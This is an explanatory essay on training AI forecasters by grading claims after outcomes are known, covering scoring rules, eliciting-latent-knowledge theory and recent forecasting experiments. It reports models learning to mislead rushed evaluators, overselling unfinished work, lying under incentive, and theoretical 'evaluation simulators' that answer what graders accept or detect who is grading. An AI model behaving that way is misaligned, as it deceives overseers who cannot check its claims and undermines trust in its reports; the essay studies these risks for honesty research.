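# Training AI on Claims That Are Checked Later: Forecasts, Delayed Rewards and Honesty

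## What it means to check an AI's claims later

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by grading their answers. A high grade makes the model more likely to give similar answers. The grade usually comes within minutes, from a person, another model or an automatic test. In delayed verification, developers wait to grade an answer until the facts are known. For example, if a model predicts that a court will overturn a ruling, they grade the prediction after the court decides. Researchers have mostly used this method to make models better at forecasting. It might also achieve the harder goal of making models honest about matters that the people who train and supervise them cannot judge for themselves.

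Immediate grading fails when the grader does not know the right answer, because the grader can then reward only what looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which a second model learns to imitate people's ratings and the language model is then trained to score well with that imitation. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage several thousand words long. After RLHF, the share of answers they approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the version of the experiment, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators in one version accepted the wrong answer 41% of the time before and 65% after. The model had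 learned to cherry-pick or invent support for its mistakes. The model was small and the evaluators were rushed, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. But the same problem can arise whenever graders cannot reliably recognise which answers are correct.

Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* makes a similar complaint about newer models, based mostly on its author's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models oversold unfinished work and played down problems, mostly on tasks that are hard to check, and he attributes this mainly to how developers grade such tasks during training. This is one heavy user's impression from unusually difficult projects. He also thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would shrink greatly within a year.

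Suppose a county owns 100 old bridges. Each bridge's deck rests on bearings that let it expand in the heat. Engineers can't tell whether a bearing has cracked without jacking up the deck. An AI system has analyzed years of vibration data that no engineer has time to go through, and it reports a probability for each bridge that the bearings have cracked. Next year, crews will jack up the decks of 60 bridges and inspect the bearings. The county will demolish the other 40 without inspecting them, but traffic will cross them until they close.

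Nobody at the county can yet tell which reports are true and which only sound plausible. If the engineers grade the reports now, they will reward the ones that fit their hunches, for example that the oldest bridges have cracked and the freshly painted ones are sound. If they wait a year, they can reward the reports that match what crews find when they open 60 of the bridges. No crew will ever open the other 40, so the county has to hope that a system trained on the inspected bridges reports just as honestly on those.

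### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

Honesty is reporting what one believes, with the confidence one has. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, answers match the facts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the system is well calibrated, about 70% of the bridges to which it gives a 70% chance of cracks turn out to have them.

A system can have any of these without the others. If a faulty sensor on Bridge 12 leads the system to conclude that the bearings have cracked, and it reports this, the report is honest but inaccurate if the crew finds them sound. A report can also be accurate but dishonest. For example, the system might conclude that Bridge 12 is sound but report a crack because engineers have always graded it well for flagging old bridges, and the crew might then find a crack that the sensors had missed.

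It is even easier for a system to be calibrated without being useful or honest. If 20 of the 100 bridges have cracked bearings and the system reports a 20% chance of cracked bearings for each bridge, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for telling which bridges are affected. If the system has worked out which 20 they are, its reports are also dishonest. Conversely, an honest system can be poorly calibrated, for example if it is sincerely 95% sure of claims that prove true only 70% of the time.

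Raw accuracy can also make a system look better than it is. A system that calls every bridge sound is right about 80 of the 100. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, suspected a similar problem in the models of the time, which tended to guess that most events would not happen. In many forecasting datasets most events don't happen, so this guess scores well without any insight into the particular case.

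*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard way to distinguish honesty from accuracy. It calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. The paper favours public standards for truthfulness over standards for honesty, partly because a checker can compare a statement with the world without establishing what the system believes. It also describes a loophole in rewarding honesty alone. If training rewards both sincerity and stating a convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

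Delayed verification tests truthfulness rather than honesty. The crews inspect the bearings without examining what the system believes, so the reward depends on accuracy, and any honesty has to be a by-product.

More capable models are not necessarily more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models by asking each about a fact several times in neutral terms and treating a consistent reply as the model's belief. It then put the same fact into a situation that gave the model a reason to lie, such as drafting a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models are now old, so the exact rates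 matter less than the direction of the two correlations.

Their method also depends on a neutral question that the model has no incentive to answer falsely. The county has no such question, because the one it would ask, "Have the bearings on Bridge 12 cracked?", is the one it grades. If grading has trained the system to answer that question insincerely, asking it again in a neutral tone will get the same insincere answer.

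### Who knows the answer, and when

Some claims can be checked now, some later and some never. The county can check the report on a bridge now if a crew has its deck jacked up this week. It can check the reports on the 60 scheduled bridges later, but it will never check the reports on the 40 that it demolishes. Similarly, a programmer can run a piece of code against its tests at once, but a claim about an election can't be checked until the votes are counted. Forecasters call a question resolved once a named source has settled it. A never-resolving question has a true answer, or at least a best one, but no source will ever settle it. Cost often determines whether and when a claim can be checked. For example, the county could pay to open a few of the 40 bridges before demolishing them.

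It matters when an AI system's answer is graded, and also who knows the correct answer when the system gives its own.

| Case | Does the AI know? | Do the overseers know? | When can they grade? | With the bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | No | Yes | At once | Which bridges closed last winter, for a system whose data stop in autumn |
| Live question | No | No | After the event | Which bridges will close next winter |
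| Hidden fact that comes out | Yes | No | When it comes out | Bearings on the 60 bridges due for inspection |
| Hidden fact that never comes out | Yes | No | Never | Bearings on the 40 bridges due for demolition |

"Know" is shorthand here. The system may only have much better evidence than its overseers, as it does with the vibration data.

Backtests are possible because every language model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text contains no events. Researchers take events that happened after that date, show the model only what people had published before each one, and ask for a forecast. The outcomes are already known, so researchers can grade the forecast immediately. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) contrasts this with live questions, where each round of testing has to wait for the outcomes and scores from different periods are hard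 to compare because the questions differ. A backtest requires that no information about the outcome reach the model before it makes its forecast.

Most forecasting experiments are backtests. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training on live questions. The paper also reviews earlier work that used real outcomes as the reward, and finds that it relied on fixed sets of questions that had already resolved.

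The most important case for honesty is one where the model has information that its overseers lack. In a backtest, the overseers have the outcome and the model does not, so the model cannot conceal it. The model can still misreport its confidence, for example by reporting 60% when its estimate is 80%, so a backtest is relevant to one part of honesty. But a model that learns to forecast last winter's closures never has to choose whether to disclose a fact that only it has. Live questions don't create that choice either, because neither the model nor the overseers have the outcome yet. To learn anything directly about a case like the bridge bearings, an experimenter has to arrange for the model to have information that the graders lack and then let the graders find it out.

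### How outcomes become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a model according to a numerical reward. The model answers the same question several times, and the answers differ because language models choose their words partly at random. Once the outcome is available, the program scores each answer and compares the score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind above-average answers more likely and the reasoning behind below-average ones less likely. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) sampled four answers per question. They gave the model in training only text from before the forecast date and used a separate model with access to later news to determine what had happened.

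That division of labour keeps the overseers' opinions at the time of the forecast out of the reward, but a person or program still has to judge the result from the record, and can get it wrong. In the bridge example, the reward depends on the crew's written finding, which will usually but not always match the state of the bearing.

The most common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose that in four attempts the system gives Bridge 12 a 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% chance of cracks, and the crew finds a crack. The scores are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.64, with an average of 0.275, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to 90% and 70% and weakens the rest. If the bearing had been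 sound, the same procedure would have weakened the reasoning that led to 90%, even if that was the sensible reading of the vibration data. A single outcome depends partly on luck, so the method needs many questions for the luck to average out.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also penalizes a forecaster for withholding knowledge, which a calibration check can miss. Suppose 20 of 100 bridges are cracked. Calling every bridge certainly sound gives an average score of 0.20, and giving each a 20% chance of being cracked gives 0.16. A system that knows which bridges are cracked, and says 95% for those and 5% for the others, scores 0.0025, so it would do worse by withholding what it knows and saying 20% for all of them. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

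That incentive applies only where answers are checked. Suppose two systems have identical scores on the 60 inspected bridges. One reports what it believes about every bridge. The other is an evaluation simulator, a system that answers with what its grader will accept as true. When a crew is going to open the bearing, both systems give the same answer, because the best guess at what the crew will find is the system's own view of the bearing. The county therefore can't tell from these scores which system it has trained. On the 40 bridges due for demolition, the only grader is an engineer with a hunch, so the two systems' answers can differ.

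### From predicting events to training on them

Early work suggested that forecasting might help with questions beyond human judgement. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) wanted models to give calibrated and truthful answers to questions too hard or too costly for people to answer. Forecasting questions suited this aim because they are difficult at first but "eventually become easy to evaluate", whereas people may struggle to recognise a better answer to an open problem in philosophy.

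"Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks" introduced a dataset of 6,707 questions from public forecasting tournaments, paired with a news archive sorted by date so that a model could read only news published before each event. The best model got 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 92% for the combined forecast of the human participants and 50% for guessing. One of the models learned to predict a blend of the crowd's forecast and the actual outcome, so human opinion was still part of the training.

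Two years later, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, came much closer to the crowd's accuracy. Their system searched for news, reasoned about it in writing and averaged several forecasts. For training, they had a model produce many forecasts on past questions, kept those that had beaten the crowd, and trained a new model to imitate them. On 914 later questions, the full system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.208 for the best model without news search. Outcomes now determined which examples the new model learned from, but it still learned by imitating a fixed set of texts.

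Reinforcement learning on resolved questions followed in 2025. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed, so a smaller error gave a higher reward. Apart from some penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, the reward depended on what had happened, not on what anyone had thought likely. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) then described a way to generate training questions in bulk from daily news, with free-text answers instead of yes or no.

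In 2026, Han and colleagues took the step from past events to future ones. They had models forecast events due the next day, stored the forecasts with the models' reasoning, and added the rewards the following evening.

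## What formal arguments show about rewarding answers by later outcomes

The theoretical case for delayed verification starts with a short proof that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The proof covers only answers that someone checks. Theorems from 2026 address unchecked answers and show that, under their conditions, even perfect grading during training does not guarantee an honest system.

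### Why honesty earns the best expected score

Suppose the system believes that the chance of a cracked bearing on Bridge 12 is p, and it reports q. If the crew finds a crack, the Brier score is (1 − q)². If the crew finds the bearing sound, the score is q². The system therefore expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

A lower score is better. The term p(1 − p) comes from the system's own uncertainty, and the report can't change it. The other term, (q − p)², is zero if the system reports what it believes and positive otherwise. If the system believes an event is 80% likely but reports 60%, its expected score is 0.20, instead of the 0.16 it would get by reporting 80%.

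Some questions ask for a name or a short phrase, so the system chooses both an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The ordinary Brier score doesn't work for these questions, because the system can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong. For example, if asked which of the county's bridges will close first next winter, it could name a bridge in another country and state a confidence of 0%.

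*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* avoids this with a reward, where higher is better, of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If p is now the chance, in the system's view, that its chosen answer is right, it expects

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best report is again q = p, which earns p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the system also does best by naming the answer it thinks is most likely. The bridge in another country now earns 0, the lowest average score an honest forecaster can get.

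This reward equals the negative of the ordinary Brier score, plus one point if the answer is right. A smaller bonus would not always be enough. With a bonus of half a point, an honest forecaster whose best answer has a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.04, so it would do better to give the absurd answer, which scores 0.

The paper combines this reward with a further one for accuracy. An extra point for a right answer adds p to the expected reward, whatever confidence the system states, and the total becomes

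p + p² − (q − p)².

The best report is still q = p, and its expected reward rises from p² to p + p². The extra point gives the system no reason to exaggerate its confidence, because q does not appear in the added term. But it gives the system more reason to look for a better answer to a hard question. If more thought raises the chance of being right from 1% to 5%, the expected reward rises by only 0.0024 without the extra point and by 0.0424 with it. This may explain why training on the Brier-style reward alone hurt exploration on hard questions in the paper's experiments.

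### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that someone scores the system's report, and that the report does not influence whether they do. Suppose the county inspected a bridge only when the system put the chance of a crack at 50% or more, and gave uninspected bridges a perfect score of 0. The system would do best by reporting less than 50% for every bridge. Inspecting bridges at random avoids this problem. If a crew inspects each bridge with probability r, whatever the report, and nobody scores the rest, the part of the expected score that the system controls is r(q − p)², which is still lowest at q = p.

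Grading the unopened bridges by hunch spoils this. Let h be the engineer's own estimate, and suppose the engineer scores unopened bridges by their distance from it. The system then wants to minimise

r(q − p)² + (1 − r)(q − h)²,

and the best report is q = rp + (1 − r)h. A system that believes 90%, knows that the engineer thinks 20%, and faces a 60% chance of inspection does best to report 62%. If it can't tell which bridges crews will open, the county would get more honest reports by leaving the rest ungraded. If it can tell, it does best to report 90% where a crew is coming and 20% where only the engineer will grade it.

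The score must also be the forecaster's only incentive that depends on its report. The Brier score penalizes small distortions only slightly. Reporting 85% instead of 80% adds just 0.0025 to the expected loss, so even a weak competing reward can distort the report. If the engineers like confident warnings and add a reward of 0.1 times the reported probability q, the best report becomes p + 0.05, where p is the probability the forecaster actually believes.

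Finally, the forecast must not affect the outcome. A report cannot cause a bearing to crack, but a forecast that a bridge will close next winter might prompt repairs that keep it open.

Even where all these conditions hold, the proofs apply to a forecaster that wants a good score and is about to be scored. A language model in everyday use usually gets no reward for its answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, compare this with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays only the second-highest. Bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer hands it over to the winner. Training has to produce a system that answers honestly even when no reward follows, and the proofs about scoring rules don't show whether it will.

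### Facts that the grader cannot see

Friedl and colleagues study this problem with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables connected by arrows. Arrows run from causes to effects, and from whatever a decision-maker can see to its decision. Variables with an arrow into the decision are observable to that decision-maker, and all others are latent.

In the bridge example, the vibration data are observable for the system and the state of the bearing is latent. The paper's own examples include a drone whose human operator receives its laser measurements but cannot interpret them. The paper is about facts that are latent for the people who ask the questions, whether or not the AI can observe them directly. Those people can base rewards only on what they observe, so the diagram has no arrow from the bearing to the reward.

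A latent fact may later become observable. Before September 1846, astronomers had only inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Then Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision. Friedl and colleagues doubt that all facts of interest will ever be directly observable, but they note that developers may sometimes seek better tools or information in the same way to give better feedback. The county gets better information about 60 bridges when its crews jack up the decks.

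The paper separates truthfulness from honesty much as *Truthful AI* does, but it counts an answer as honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. A system that answers "cracked" is honest whether it is 55% or 99% sure of a crack. Friedl and colleagues chose this narrower definition, which leaves out confidence, because chatbots mostly make plain assertions.

Theorem 4.1 states that a system is truthful exactly when it is honest if two conditions hold: its observations settle the answer, and it is capable enough to get close to the highest possible reward however circumstances shift. Its best guess is then always right. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that such a system must have a nearly correct model of the causes at work. As that model improves, the probability the system assigns to the true answer approaches 1.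 Once that probability passes one half, the true answer is the system's best guess.

The result holds for "almost all" environments that meet some further conditions. The best policy must depend on the circumstances, the answer must affect nothing except the reward, and the system and its developers must describe the world with the same variables. The requirement that the observations determine the answer is the hardest to meet in forecasting. Vibration data might establish that a bridge already has a crack, but no measurement taken in autumn can establish which bridges will close next winter.

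Rewarding true answers can still favour honest ones when the truth is uncertain. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. After the match, an infallible video review checks every call, and the referee gets a reward for each correct one. The referee's best policy is to make the call that seems most likely to be right, which is the honest policy, even though some calls will be wrong. This form of delayed verification works because, as with the Brier score, honest answers earn the highest expected reward.

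### When the grader makes mistakes

Theorem 5.1 covers graders whose mistakes the system can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the system can observe, the best guess about the fact differs from the best guess about the grader's verdict. If such mistakes occur in training, every system that gets the highest possible reward is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator.

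Suppose the engineers grade all the reports this week, and they mark every bridge over 60 years old as cracked. The system can tell from the vibration data that one 70-year-old bridge is sound, but it earns the reward for that bridge only by answering "cracked". To earn every reward, it has to say something it does not believe. A system that hadn't noticed the engineers' habit would answer honestly and score worse, so under this kind of grading, systems become less honest as they get better at earning rewards.

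Unpredictable mistakes do less harm. If the engineers graded carefully but wrote down the wrong verdict for one bridge in ten, at random, the system could not exploit the errors, and its best answer would still be the most likely state of the bearing.

Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result that the paper's title refers to, assumes that the grader makes no mistakes during training but would err in at least one kind of situation outside the training cases. It also assumes that the training method does not favor one system over another when both do equally well in training. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

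The proof compares a system that aims to state the most likely fact with one that aims to match the grader. When the grader is always right, both systems give the same answers and get full marks. Their answers would differ where the grader would be wrong, but the proof assumes that training contains no such cases.

This result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. Friedl and colleagues count a training method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. The conclusion follows easily from that premise. The proof's contribution is to show that an evaluation simulator is among the systems that get full marks, but it does not show that training will produce one, or how often. The theorem shows that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest system if they judge it only by its answers and have no other reason to expect honesty.

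### Replacing the grader with the record

Apart from the referee's video review, the paper does not discuss delaying grading until the facts are known. Extending its theorems to delayed verification is an inference, not a result in the paper.

On the 60 bridges that crews will open, waiting a year removes the engineers' hunches from the reward. If the crews record what is there, or err only at random, no learnable mistakes remain and Theorem 5.1 no longer applies. With accurate findings, honesty is among the best policies on all 60 bridges, including any where the engineers' predictable mistakes would have made dishonesty the best policy.

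Theorem 5.2 still applies. "Report what I believe" and "predict what the crew will record" earn the same reward on all 60 bridges. They give different answers where the record is wrong or missing. The answers also depend on whether a system predicts the findings of crews in particular or the verdict of whoever is grading. In each column of this table, the bearing is cracked and the system believes it is.

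| What the system has learned to do | Crew opens the bridge and the crack is in plain view | Crew opens the bridge but the crack is where crews never look | County demolishes the bridge unopened; its fresh paint makes engineers assume it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what it believes | Cracked | Cracked | Cracked |
| Predict what a crew would record | Cracked | Sound | Cracked |
| Predict what the grader will accept | Cracked | Sound | Sound |

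Theorem 5.1 applies again in the middle case. If the system can recognise cracks that crews will miss, those misses are learnable mistakes. Suppose 2 of the 60 bridges have such cracks, and the system always reports either a 95% or a 5% chance that a bridge is cracked. If its reports correctly predict the crews' findings, its average Brier score is 0.0025. If they follow its own beliefs, which are correct, its score is 0.0325, thirteen times worse. Training would therefore favour dishonest reports on those two bridges, and checking more bridges of the same kind would not help.

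Random errors in the record have a milder effect. If crews record the wrong finding for one bearing in ten, a system that is 95% sure of a crack should expect one to be recorded with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score reward reporting the probability of the outcome used for scoring, which here is the recorded finding, so the system gets its best expected score by reporting 86%. It still counts as honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because "cracked" is still its best guess, but the number it reports is no longer its confidence in the crack.

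Existing forecasting experiments have gaps of this kind too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* took each correct answer from a news article and used a small language model to judge whether the forecaster's answer matched it. According to the paper, manual checks found the grading correct at least 95% of the time. Random errors would matter little, but if the grading model regularly accepted a certain kind of vague answer, a forecaster could learn to give vague answers. News articles also sometimes report events late, which can put the wrong date on an outcome. The researchers did not apply their more elaborate date checks to the training questions because of the cost.

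How far the record can differ from the fact depends on the question. Asking who becomes prime minister is almost the same as asking whom parliament announces, but whether a minister took a bribe is a different question from whether a court convicts. On questions like the first, the record and the fact rarely differ, so a system gains little by predicting the record rather than the fact, and developers cannot tell from its answers which one it is predicting.

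An evaluation simulator might do little harm on the 40 bridges that nobody will open if it generalises from the crews' findings, but it might do a great deal of harm if it has learned to detect who is grading.

### Which rule training is likely to find

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a learning method tends to find some more readily than others. This tendency is the method's inductive bias. The theorems do not specify this bias, which determines whether the outcome that "may" occur in Theorem 5.2 is unlikely or likely.

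*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had already described the problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. Its developers train it to answer questions about the vault, using cases simple enough for people to judge. The AI might become a "direct translator", which puts its own understanding into words, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude and answers with that. If the people who label the training cases never make mistakes, both get identical scores, and according to the report it is not obvious which one training would produce. If the people do make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

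The optimistic view is that honesty is the simpler rule. The AI already has to understand what is happening in the vault to predict the video, so the most natural way to answer a question may be to use that understanding. Christiano's essay *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes this as a common hope. After seven years of talking with machine learning researchers, he had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. Many researchers who specialised in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, were very sceptical.

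Delayed verification strengthens the optimistic view in one respect. To predict what a crew will find, a system has to work out the state of the bearing and then estimate what the crew will notice, whereas it could imitate an engineer's hunches from the bridge's age and paint alone. If crews are reliable, the second step is unnecessary, and a learning method that favours simple rules might never develop it. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that the direct translator would have an advantage over the human simulator if developers could train on cases where people watching the video would be fooled but someone had another way to find out what happened.

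They did not think this would be enough in the worst case. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video truthfully. A system that imitates an ordinary viewer would get some answers wrong. But the system could instead learn to imitate an ideal viewer who considers every trick a person might think of. Its answers would match the operator's labels throughout training, and it would fail only when the AI later used a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

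The same difficulty appears in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), which reviews 197 proposals from a contest for ways to get AI systems to report what they know. Some entrants suggested training on the judgments of a series of better and better evaluators, in the hope that the system would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the system might learn to imitate an evaluator who was somewhat better than any in training but could still miss some kinds of deception. Labelling each judgment with the evaluator who made it would not solve this, because the system might learn how each evaluator answers and behave badly when asked for an answer that none of them could have given. The county would face this problem if it mixed engineers' grades with crews' findings and told the system which was which.

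Rewarding answers for helping people predict what they will see next fails for a different reason. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the camera will go on showing a diamond, and a person who believes the diamond is safe will predict the video correctly. ARC concluded that a human simulator's answers would be more useful for such predictions than honest ones. Later evidence helps only if it reveals whether the answer was true, and more footage from the same camera does not.

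Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy* gives another reason for pessimism. An AI that already needs to predict people can reuse that ability to work out which answers will score well, whereas honest answers may need new machinery to turn its own concepts into language. This concern applies to forecasting because language models learn from the start to predict what people write, and the outcome of a forecasting question usually reaches the training program as something a person wrote. A model that has learned to anticipate news reports may need to learn less to predict the recorded outcome than to report its own beliefs.

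Training for honesty early, before a system becomes very capable, might avoid this. A simple system's concepts are close to human ones, so honest translation should be easy to learn, and each later improvement would then require only a small adjustment. Several contest entrants proposed versions of this idea, and ARC linked them to a view common among machine learning researchers. ARC's counterexample is a system that develops a new way of predicting the world alongside the old one. Translating the new concepts honestly could be more complex than adding a human simulator for that part alone. The bridge system might start by reporting honestly on measurements that engineers understand, such as how fast a deck sways. If it later found a predictive pattern that engineers have no name for, it might answer questions that depend on the pattern by predicting what the engineers would accept.

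ARC's researchers deliberately reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that keep working as AI systems become far more capable than people. Like Theorem 5.2, their counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. The optimistic arguments are not quantified either, because nobody has measured how much simpler honest reporting is for a neural network.

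Even a large number of resolved questions may not settle whether a system will answer honestly where people can't check. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, another 2021 essay, Christiano points out that there are only a few real jumps between kinds of question, and that one of them is from questions people can check to questions they never get right. Ten thousand resolved forecasts may vary widely in subject and still all be questions people can check. He also suggests that developers could improve the odds of honesty by training a system to give correct answers where they can check them and at least plausible answers elsewhere. The resulting system would either tell the truth or bluff very convincingly. Since it would already have to tell the truth on everything checkable, telling the truth everywhere might be the easiest rule to learn.

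Christiano wanted researchers to test this on language models by holding back one kind of question during training. He thought good results could be falsely reassuring, because honest answers to ordinary questions resemble text the models have already read, unlike honest answers about things no human knows. He put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50%.

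## Training experiments on events that have already happened

The theorems do not show what happens when someone trains a real language model on outcomes. Since 2025, several teams have tried this, nearly always with backtests.

Three of these runs are documented in enough detail to compare closely. Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on questions from Polymarket. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on questions that another model wrote. In March 2026 Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, described a larger run in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines. Two of the runs also used questions from Metaculus, a site that hosts forecasting tournaments.

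| | Polymarket model | OpenForecaster 8B | Mantic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Training questions | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | 52,183 generated from news and 2,000 from Metaculus | About 10,000 generated |
| Form of answer | Probability of yes | Mostly a short answer with a confidence | Probability that an event happens by a date |
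| Context supplied | News headlines from before the forecast date | Up to five news excerpts, at least a month older than the outcome | A research summary prepared by search agents |
| Reward | Brier score with its sign reversed, adjusted for the quality of the text | A point for a right answer plus a Brier-style reward; Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions | Brier score with its sign reversed |
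| Test | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 302 news questions, May to August 2025 | A Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025 |

### A small model against a betting market

For each Polymarket question, Turtel and colleagues picked a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and ended with a probability. They trained it on each question only once because a second pass led to severe overfitting, as the model had already learned how the events turned out.

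The final version of the paper, from November 2025, reports the scores below. To get the calibration error, the researchers sorted each forecaster's answers into ten equal groups by stated probability, measured the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of events that happened, and averaged the gaps.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
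| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model improved on the starting model by 0.025 on 1,265 questions, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The evidence that it beats o1, a much larger model, is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score runs from 0.178 to 0.203, which includes o1's score. A question-by-question comparison is more sensitive because both models answered the same questions, and it finds a significant difference, but only at the 5% level. A second version, trained with a slightly different method, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not significant.

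The source of the last part of the gain is also hard to identify. A single model trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. To reach 0.190, the team both added the 100,000 generated questions and combined seven forecasts, and combining forecasts usually helps even without this training.

Turtel and colleagues then simulated betting. On every test question, the model bought one share that would be worth $1 if the bet won, and paid an extra cent to cover costs. It bet on "yes" if its forecast was above the market price and "no" if it was below. It spent $433 and made a profit of $52, or 12%, while o1 made $39. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still make money if it tends to be on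 the right side when the two disagree.

The $13 lead over o1 could easily be luck. If the two models took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions, chance alone would give the difference between their profits a standard deviation of about $14. The untrained model also made a profit, so some of the return probably comes from flaws in the prices. The simulation assumes that a bettor can always buy at one cent above the last quoted price, but that quote may be out of date in a thinly traded market.

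Besides penalizing gibberish and missing explanations, an automatic scorer could add points for an explanation it rated highly. This matters for honesty because the explanation was graded immediately on how good it looked, while only the number at the end of each answer got a delayed check against the facts. Delayed verification should replace grading based on how good an explanation looks.

### Questions written from the news

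Prediction markets supply too few questions for large training runs, and most of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Bad reasoning still gets these right about half the time, which makes the reward noisy, but it rarely gets the right answer when that answer is a name. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* therefore used a language model to draft three questions from each of 248,321 news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. A second model removed drafts that the article did not clearly answer, kept the best one from each article, and rewrote questions that gave away the answer. About 7% of the drafts remained after this filtering.

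In an early test, a model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 that had only had the hints removed. Training on free-form questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final run included 2,000 of those.

On the 302 test questions, from five news outlets that had supplied no training questions, OpenForecaster 8B got a better Brier-style score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about fifteen times its size. It named the right answer more often than the even larger Qwen3-235B, but less often than several other big models. With 302 questions, the 95% margin of error on a model's accuracy can be as large as 5.6 percentage points either way, so close rankings mean little. The same training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, by 25 points, which is well outside that margin. The researchers had picked Llama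 because it had no earlier reinforcement learning, so some of that gain may come from learning to reason at length before answering rather than from learning about forecasting.

Supplying news excerpts raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models tested, even though the excerpts stopped a month before the outcome.

### Research supplied in advance

Mantic's system splits forecasting into two stages. For a question about whether the United States will attack Venezuela by the end of the year, search agents first look for information such as reports of military movements and statements by the president, and summarize what they find. A second model reads the summary and describes when the event might happen as a weighted mix of scenarios, such as an attack within weeks or none for years. The probability of an attack before the deadline is calculated from this mix. Mantic trained only the second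 model and prepared all the summaries beforehand.

The test used the Metaculus baseline score, which is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Always answering 50% scores 0, and giving every true outcome 100% scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the true outcomes rose from about 65% to about 69%. A forecaster who answered 18.8% every time, the share of yes answers in the previous quarter's tournament, would have scored 22.3.

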